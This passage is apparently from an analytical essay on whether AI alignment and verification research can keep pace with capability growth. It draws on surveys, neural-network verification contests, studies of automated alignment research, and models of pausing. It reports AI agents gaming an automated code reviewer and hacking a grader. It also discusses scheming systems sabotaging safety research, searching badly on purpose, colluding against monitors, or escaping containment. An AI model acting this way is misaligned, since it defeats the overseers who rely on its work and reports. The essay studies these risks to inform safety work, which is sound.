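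A more recent survey covered attendees of a summit on existential risk in February 2026, 59 of whom allowed the organisers to publish their answers. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of existing by 2033. The median estimate of the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 per cent, but individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

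The organisers did not ask how fast alignment science was advancing. In memos shared at the event, some attendees argued that the problem could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought that today's models are misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable. Only 15 per cent of respondents put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources. That could mean they thought the research was going well, that more resources would not speed it up, or that other areas were more neglected.

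Neither sample is representative. One critic guessed that the people invited to the summit represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and noted that organisers had recommended memos on some of the survey's topics. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. People who think the problem is easy or AGI is very far off are also less likely to work on AI safety or attend a summit like this.

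In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, partly because current models seem to him more aligned than he had expected. According to Transformer, the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. The revision therefore reflects his view of how well alignment is going already. In the worked example, it changes the verification frontier's starting point but not its speed.

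Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, had worked better than he expected. He also said that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped, and that a lot breaks down once models are far beyond human ability.

Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Reducing the risk by a factor of one million takes about 20 halvings. If developers had until 2033, the median date in the summit survey, they would have to halve the risk roughly every four months for seven years. Nobody knows whether they are doing so, because nobody can measure the risk.

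### Two targets with dates

Companies have occasionally set deadlines for solving alignment problems. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning a superintelligence within four years, largely by building an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

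The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote afterwards that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The team's four-year deadline, July 2027, has not yet passed.

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a narrower target, that interpretability should be able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He predicted more cautiously that, on its current path, the field would probably have a dependable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years. He worried that AI was advancing too fast to allow that much time.

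The evidence since then is mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, listed among the team's publications in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, reports disappointing results on practical tasks and a decision to give this work lower priority. The team later argued for a more pragmatic approach to interpretability that puts less emphasis on understanding a whole network. These results don't rule out reaching Amodei's target, since they come from one laboratory's work with one tool and other tools may do better.

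Amodei asked for more time in 2026, arguing, in Gan's summary, that slower capability growth could allow an extra year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing. This suggests that a few months before 2027, Amodei did not think the work was nearly finished.

Targets like these are better evidence of what a company hoped to do than of how fast the science can advance. The superalignment team's record is particularly weak evidence of how hard its problem is, because the team broke up before it had used half of its allotted time. Its history is still relevant to premise 2, because research can fall behind schedule when a company reassigns people and computing power, and any realistic estimate of the pace has to allow for that.

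### Better behaviour and higher stakes

Developers can measure how often their current models misbehave, and on many of these measures the models are improving. The computer scientist Boaz Barak describes this trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), using graphs he drew from intuition rather than data. He thinks models become more aligned as they become more capable, for instance by following their developers' written specifications more closely. But he thinks the improvement is too slow to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Models remain vulnerable to deliberate attack, are sometimes dishonest, and still exploit flaws in how people score their work.

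Both halves of Barak's claim can be true at once. Suppose a model's rate of serious misbehaviour halves every year, while the harm a single failure can do triples. The expected harm from each action then grows by 50% a year (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the results of every alignment test improve each year. If people also use the model more, total expected harm grows even faster.

Barak thinks closing the gap will take repeated rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and the control of large groups of agents, rather than a single clever idea. On this view the work is partly serial, although a round of experiments takes months, not the decades in Soares's model.

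Barak is more encouraged that, in his view, alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably become too capable for people to supervise reliably. Many researchers expected progress to stall at that point, because the standard training method relies on human judgements of a model's answers. Barak thinks it has continued partly because developers can use some models to monitor others. Such monitoring works only as long as the models do not scheme or collude to a significant degree. If they began to, he warns, researchers would find it hard even to measure alignment, let alone improve it.

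Measures of misbehaviour can also saturate, as capability tests do. Once a measured rate has fallen to essentially zero, as one did at Anthropic, further improvement doesn't show up in it. Showing that the true rate is below a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If the tolerable failure rate has to halve every four months to keep pace with capabilities, the number of trials has to grow eightfold each year, even assuming that the trials resemble real use.

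### How large a network anyone can check by proof

Formal verification comes closest to having a proper record of progress. In an annual contest, VNN-COMP, programs try to prove facts about neural networks, working on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have for every input in that range. A program scores points for proving the property or finding an input that violates it, and loses fifteen times as many for a wrong answer.

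The best programs now work in broadly the same way:

1. They take the permitted range of inputs and calculate limits on the values that the first layer of the network can produce.
2. They carry these limits forward through each later layer, allowing a margin for whatever they cannot calculate exactly.
3. If the limits on the final output rule out a violation, the proof is complete.
4. If they don't, the program splits the problem into cases, for example one in which a particular artificial neuron is switched on and one in which it is off, and repeats the calculation for each case.

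The method slows down at the fourth step. Splitting on n neurons can produce up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases, so some problems of modest size can require more computation than any computer can do. Much of the progress in the field consists of finding tighter limits, so that fewer splits are needed.

The problem sets give an idea of how far this has come. These are four of those that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe:

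| Network | Parameters | What a program has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, classifies sentences | About 4,000 | Small changes to a sentence do not change its class |
| ACAS Xu, helps aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice to the pilot meets set rules in stated flight conditions |
| ViT, small transformers that classify images | Up to 76,000 | A tiny change in colour values does not change the class |
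| VGGNet16, classifies photographs | 138 million | A small change to some or all pixels does not change the class |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the contest. Most companies keep the size of their frontier models secret, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The ViT networks are more like language models in that both are transformers, but Kimi K2 is about 13 million times their size. The team that contributed the ViT networks deliberately made them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify.

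The growth rate of verification depends heavily on which years are measured. The tool Reluplex checked the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, and VGGNet16 joined the contest in 2022. Over those five years, the size of the largest network that researchers attempted doubled every four and a half months, about as fast as METR's time horizon has grown recently. At that rate, a proof about a trillion-parameter network would be less than five years away. But VGGNet16 was still the largest network in 2025, so the measure did not grow at all over the following three years, and at that rate the proof would never come.

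Neither rate is very reliable, because difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier than you would expect from the number of parameters. Progress can also mean faster proofs. Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas programs in the 2025 contest had about two minutes for each.

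The properties to be proved are a bigger problem than the size of the networks. In one set of problems, a program has to show that a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. The safeNLP problems come closest to the safety of chatbots. They concern questions such as whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The proof covers only a small classifier, not the much larger language model that first turns each sentence into numbers. No problem in the contest concerns deception or the pursuit of power, which nobody can yet define precisely enough for a program to check.

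The programs also make mistakes. Under the stricter of two ways of judging the main problem set, Kaulen and colleagues found wrong answers or missing counterexamples from three of the seven programs they ranked. Some violations appeared on one type of computer but not on another because of rounding. The organisers eventually want each program to supply a proof that other software can check, which is how mathematicians came to trust proofs too long to read. For larger networks, one team offers a method with only a probabilistic guarantee. Giving up certainty to handle larger networks is probably the more realistic approach for frontier models.

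### The range of rates that the evidence allows

The evidence supports steady improvement in how systems like today's behave and in the tools for monitoring them. It is also compatible with anything from almost no progress to success within a few years in aligning systems far beyond human ability.

The worked example's scale gives a rough idea of how wide that range is. On that scale, the verification frontier has to rise from 0 to the critical level of 50. Suppose each dated estimate referred to reaching that level, starting today. This assumption is generous to all of them, since OpenAI and Soares were writing about alignment in general and Amodei about interpretability alone.

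| Basis | Years to reach 50 | Units per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's goal from 2023 | 4 | 12.5 |
| Amodei's forecast from 2025 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Soares's toy model from 2022 | At least 25 | 2 or less |

The fastest of these rates comes from the goal of a team that no longer exists, and the slowest comes from an illustration with invented numbers. The actual rate could fall outside the table's range. It would be near zero if researchers never found the missing concepts, and it could jump if someone made a discovery like the ones that led to quantum physics.

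Whether premise 2 holds then depends heavily on the deadline. In the worked example, developers build the critical system in year 2, so the frontier would have to rise by 25 units a year, twice the rate that even OpenAI's goal implies. If the critical system is seven years away, near the summit's median date for AGI, a little over 7 units a year would be enough. The rates implied by OpenAI's goal and the faster half of Amodei's forecast would be fast enough to meet that deadline, but those implied by the slower half and Soares's model would not.

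## Whether AI systems can speed up the research that checks them

Most estimates of how fast alignment science advances assume that people do the research. OpenAI's 2023 goal was an exception, since its team planned to build an AI system that would do much of the research. If such a system becomes possible, verification could reach the critical level much sooner than past rates of progress suggest. This possibility is the most serious objection to premise 2.

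Google DeepMind's plans already allow for AI to help with safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030 and will then speed up the research that produces their successors. In that case, people would have very little calendar time to notice problems and react, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work. For sufficiently powerful systems, the company does not plan to rely on human supervisors alone, because supervision gets harder as the gap in capability between a system and its supervisor grows.

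### Failures that a benchmark can measure

The most direct test so far comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, described AI agents that try to train misbehaviour out of small language models. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

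1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then writes a short paper proposing a training method.
2. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on a single chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and disqualifies the method if the model has become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

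The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours, and they contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

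Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could try again after every result, while the people never saw how their ideas scored and had no chance to improve them. The agents' figure is also the best score among about 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, it is partly luck. The study is better evidence for a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour, so even an inefficient search is cheap.

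This is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of faults that people already know how to measure. Verification also has to deal with faults that nobody has thought to measure, where the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main ways their approach could go wrong.

### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no benchmark. They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credit for using the model, and additional credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

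The researchers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and stayed with whatever was left. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

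Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Developers have also released stronger models since. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agents could also send their drafts to an AI reviewer. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Current models may therefore be better at judging research than at doing it, which would be encouraging for verification. Kirgis and colleagues cannot confirm this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

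### What a proof checker can settle

Software can do much of the checking in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

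Mathematicians could not check the rest nearly as fast. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a wrong sign in one had undermined two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised fourteen more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

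OpenAI's staff helped to formalise the proofs in an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and took responsibility for their correctness. That is feasible for ten results but much harder for hundreds.

Even a proof that passes the checker needs some human attention. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different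 one from the paper's.

A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the conclusion is the one readers care about. That is harder for AI safety because it has no agreed definition.

### Why alignment results are harder to check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is much capability research, since developers can train a model, measure its performance and adjust the training. Alignment research is often fuzzy because researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty in a test, and judge how much these reveal about dangerous behaviour in the real world.

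People can be systematically wrong in such judgements, and an AI system trained on human approval may learn to make the mistakes that people don't notice. It can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may rush, and the agents' arguments may eventually become too difficult for anyone to follow.

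Combining the results is also difficult, even when each is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new system but share an assumption about how such systems behave. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a new system has a 50 per cent chance of scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. Each of ten studies uses a test that a harmless system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

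Now suppose there is also a one in ten chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, a scheming system passes every test. After ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 9 per cent, roughly ninety times the first estimate. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would leave it at about 9 per cent. AI systems could produce those studies in a week without making anyone safer, but a single good test of the assumption could make a large difference.

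Human researchers share assumptions too, and none of these difficulties is insurmountable in principle. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing supervision methods on problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. If non-experts using a method reach the same verdicts as the experts, that is some evidence that people could use it to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### When the AI doing the research may be misaligned

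Those problems arise even if the AI systems doing the research try their best. A scheming system could also sabotage the work, for example by helping a successor that shares its hidden aims pass safety checks.

People can still use an AI system they don't trust if they can easily check what it produces. A proof that passes a reliable checker is valid even if its author is dishonest. Likewise, if an AI system doing safety research reports that a certain prompt makes a new model lie, anyone can try the prompt. But if it reports that it searched for a week and found no such prompt, the value of that report depends on how well it searched, and a dishonest system could have searched badly on purpose. Since claims that a system is safe depend heavily on searches that found nothing, untrusted AI systems are more useful for showing that a system is unsafe than for certifying that it is safe.

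Chen and colleagues identified cheating by the agents in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's study, or 2.4 per cent. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the study reports as best for any failure came from cheating. However, these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so the true rate may be higher.

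Before people can rely on an AI system's judgement in safety research, they have to establish that the system is trustworthy, which is the kind of problem they wanted its help with.

### Systems that help align their successors

People might avoid this circularity by starting with a system simple enough to check themselves. That system would help them align and assess a slightly more capable one, which would help with the next, and so on. When they came to assess a superintelligence, they would have help from a system almost as capable.

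Bowkis and colleagues say this plan requires that the first system not be scheming and that each step be small enough for the current system and the humans working with it to align the next one. The current system and those humans must also estimate accurately how likely the next system is to be scheming. Shah and colleagues likewise rely on capabilities growing without large sudden jumps as developers put in more computing power and research, although they accept that the growth could be very fast in calendar time.

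Chen and colleagues tried something close to a single step by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The two models are 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on this kind of audit, so the score is little evidence about failures outside it.

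Small steps alone would not keep the process safe indefinitely. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of approving a misaligned successor. The chance of getting through 20 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 per cent, and for 100 steps it is about 37 per cent. If the chance of error stays the same, a failure is eventually certain. The total risk stays low only if the chance of error falls fast enough from one step to the next. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the total stays below 2 per cent however many steps there are. Making the steps half as large doubles their number, so this lowers the total risk only if it more than halves the risk of each step.

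Nobody knows whether the chance of error would fall. A more capable aligned system should be better at finding flaws in its successor. But Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to become harder, because more capable systems produce more complex work and have more ways to misbehave. The process also fails if developers deploy a successor before they finish assessing it, which they may well do if building takes less time than checking.

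### Which research speeds up more

AI can accelerate capability research as well as verification. In the worked example, developers build the critical system in year 2 and researchers can verify it in year 10. Suppose AI triples the speed of both kinds of research from the start. Developers then build the critical system after 8 months, and researchers can verify it after 3 years and 4 months. The shortfall shrinks from 8 years to 2 years and 8 months. But when the critical system is ready, the verification frontier is still at 10, the same as it was without AI.

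More generally, if capability research becomes *a* times as fast and verification research *s* times as fast, developers reach the critical level in year 2/*a* and the verification frontier reaches it in year 10/*s*. Verification arrives in time only if *s* is at least 5*a*.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of verification research | Critical system built after | Verification possible after | Shortfall |
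|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 2 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| 3 times | 3 times | 8 months | 3 years 4 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 3 times | 10 times | 8 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| 3 times | 15 times | 8 months | 8 months | None |

The required ratio is higher if the help starts later. Suppose AI systems become useful researchers only at level 35, which developers reach in year 1. At the original speeds, the critical system is then one year away and its verification is nine years away, so verification research has to speed up nine times as much as capability research. AI help can make premise 2 false, but only if it speeds up verification research much more than capability research.

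In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The share doesn't measure how much research has sped up. If people still led as much work as before, a 26 per cent share would mean only about 1.35 times as much work in total, and some of the extra work might be less valuable.

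METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before is closer to the figure required for the example. If capability research sped up that much, verification research would have to become 9.5 times as fast. Neither Anthropic's figure nor METR's shows how much safety research has sped up.

A company could deliberately give verification more of the help. Suppose it has 100 people working on capabilities and 5 on verification, and it adds 100 equally skilled AI researchers to each group. The capability group doubles in size, while the verification group becomes 21 times as large. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, that would be more than enough. This is probably the strongest reason for optimism, because a small field has the most to gain from extra researchers.

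But progress doesn't usually rise in proportion to the number of researchers. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that two teams making the same discovery are worth little more than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. AI systems doing research also need serial research time, as people do in Soares's model, because more computing power lets them run more experiments at once but doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner.

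Better tools for coordinating researchers can raise the limit. In Trammell's model, if these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research labour grows, that labour can keep accelerating progress as standard models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, progress may accelerate less, or settle at a higher but steady rate. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve.

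These limits would slow capability research too, and so postpone the deadline. The outcome in the example depends on which kind of research they slow more, and Chen and colleagues are concerned that it will be alignment research. Their agents could test hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after a system has been working for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. The agents' methods also tended to be similar, and 98 per cent of those for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique. This didn't obviously harm the agents' scores, but researchers who all use one technique are more likely to miss the same problems.

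Even a small amount of work that AI cannot speed up can make verification late. Suppose that two of the ten years of verification research in the example consist of long experiments and human review, which AI cannot speed up, and that AI can do the rest almost instantly. Verification then takes two years, which is just in time if capability research does not speed up. If capability research becomes three times as fast, verification is at least 16 months late, however many AI researchers work on it.

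## Whether slower capability growth would let the gap close

Even without help from AI, verification could arrive in time if capability research slowed down. Suppose for now that every developer accepts a slowdown and keeps to it. How would the extra time help verification?

### Slowdowns in the worked example

In the worked example, developers start at a capability level of 20 and the critical level is 50, while researchers need ten years to raise the verification frontier from 0 to 50.

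| Capability growth | Critical system exists in | Verification frontier by then | Further wait for verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units a year | Year 2 | 10 | 8 years |
| 7.5 units a year | Year 4 | 20 | 6 years |
| 5 units a year | Year 6 | 30 | 4 years |
| 3 units a year | Year 10 | 50 | None |
| 8-year pause, then 15 units a year | Year 10 | 50 | None |

Halving capability growth delays the critical system by two years, but researchers still need another six years after it arrives to verify it. Verification comes first only if growth falls below 3 units a year, a fifth of its original speed, or if developers stop for at least eight years.

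A slowdown too small to close the gap only delays the decision for people who insist on verification. The system they would have faced in year 2 arrives in year 4, still unverified, so their answer is the same. People who weigh risks by degree gain more from the delay, because two more years of research will probably have made the system somewhat safer, even if nobody can show that it is safe enough.

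### Carlsmith's model of restraint

In 2025 Carlsmith described a similar race without numbers. In his model, each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

*Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the essay that presents the model, names three abilities that this takes: extending the safety range (safety progress), judging how dangerous the next step would be (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (*capability restraint*). Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak torch (risk evaluation), and they must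 be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

The safety range differs slightly from the verification frontier, because a system may be within a developer's safety range even though nobody can show that it is. Restraint may therefore have to last until verification improves, even if the work needed to make the system safe is already done.

Carlsmith says he does not intend his diagram as a claim about how fast the safety range grows. He also leaves out many complications, including that capability has many dimensions. The model shows the purpose of restraint, but the effect of restraint depends on whether the safety range keeps growing while the capability frontier stays fixed.

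### Safety research without new models

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in no country's interest, but it also gives the main reason to doubt that slowing down would help, which is that alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier. More capable models give researchers better systems to study and can do some of the research themselves. In Carlsmith's terms, stopping the capability frontier would then stop or slow the safety range too. The paper still concludes that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

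Suppose that half of the verification frontier's 5 units a year depend on a steady supply of new models, so the frontier rises by only 2.5 units a year during a pause. An eight-year pause adds 20 units, and the two years of normal development that follow add 10, so the frontier is at 30 when developers reach 50. For the frontier to reach 50 at the same time as developers, the pause has to last 16 years (16 × 2.5 + 2 × 5 = 50), which means the critical system arrives in year 18. If capability growth slows steadily instead, and the research that depends on new models slows in proportion, growth has to fall to about 1.7 units a year, and the critical system also arrives in year 18.

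A pause would help less if researchers cannot devise checks for systems more capable than any they have studied. If capability paused at 20, the verification frontier would reach 20 in year 4 and stay there however long the pause lasted.

Some safety research does not need new frontier models. Researchers used much smaller networks in the VNN-COMP contest and Anthropic's study of automated research. But nobody has measured what share of the field's progress depends on new models.

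A pause could also allow exceptions. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, objects that a ban on nearly all AI development would not address one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is permitting the alignment research that the restraint is meant to make time for. An exception for safety research would reduce the drawbacks of a pause, but if it let researchers build more capable models to study, it could also bring the critical system closer.

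### A burst of progress once the real system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after AGI exists. He has one model with a single rate of safety progress and another that divides the future into phases. In Phase 1, researchers have only weaker systems to study and do not know which design will lead to AGI. Phase 2 begins when developers have AGI but have not deployed it. Researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions, modify it, raise its abilities slowly and use it as an assistant. Bostrom expects a burst of progress that fades as researchers use up the best ideas.

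In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, and 25 per cent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. At these rates, a 20 per cent risk at the start of Phase 2 would fall to about 14 per cent after 3.6 months and 10 per cent after 1.3 years. Five more years at the 5 per cent rate would reduce it only to 8 per cent.

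The best length for the pause depends on the risk and on how long Phase 1 lasts. In these four of his eight scenarios, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year during any Phase 1 and in the five-year stage of Phase 2:

| Time until AGI exists | Best pause if risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
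| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Most of these pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, ending exactly when one of the assumed stages ends and progress slows. The advice to pause for about a year therefore follows largely from the assumption that fast progress lasts about a year. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst, but he has no data on how long it would last.

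The same assumption can favour faster development before the pause. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent, the model's best plan would be to reach AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Slowing down today would only postpone the most productive period of research.

If verification sped up in the same proportions, the gap in the worked example would close much sooner. The verification frontier would be at 10 when developers built the critical system in year 2. The burst would then raise it to 50 in about six months to three years, depending on which of Bostrom's rates applies in Phase 1, compared with eight years without the burst.

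But in this model, people can build the critical system and study it safely before they deploy it. If an unverified system could deceive the researchers or escape from the laboratory, building it would be the irreversible decision, and the burst would come too late. This danger has some empirical support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Those agents were far below the critical level, so Bostrom's late pause is attractive only if containment works much better for much more capable systems.

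### What tests add to a pause

Another version of Bostrom's model separates making a system safer from learning whether it is safe. The risk starts at 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, and the decision-maker regards all seven as equally likely. The decision-maker gets a new test result each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. When AGI already exists and the five-year stage brings progress of 5 per cent a year, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. When that stage brings progress of 10 per cent a year, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People who get good results can stop waiting, and in this scenario they value the years saved more than the extra safety.

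Across the eight scenarios, testing raises the expected value of the outcome by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, so the gains are not evidence that verification is of little use. A test that could reliably distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 99 per cent risk would be worth far more.

### Gan's model of pacing

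Bostrom's models mainly concern when to launch. Gan models the development that comes before, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger:

- *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world. It accumulates for every month that people keep the model.
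- *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates for every unit of capability gained, however quickly developers gain it.

If F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e<sup>−S</sup>

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and "speed" is the capability gained per month. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. It can reduce the total danger only if S grows enough in the meantime.

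Most of the numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, or are Gan's own assumptions:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability if government caps each company's risk | 40% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
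| Time a rival needs to catch up | 12 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Fall in all later hazard from a month of safety research | 8.3% | Calculated to match the 40% figure |

Gan treats the 40 per cent figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce it. The model therefore provides no independent evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan says that the numbers only show what the AI Futures Project's judgements imply.

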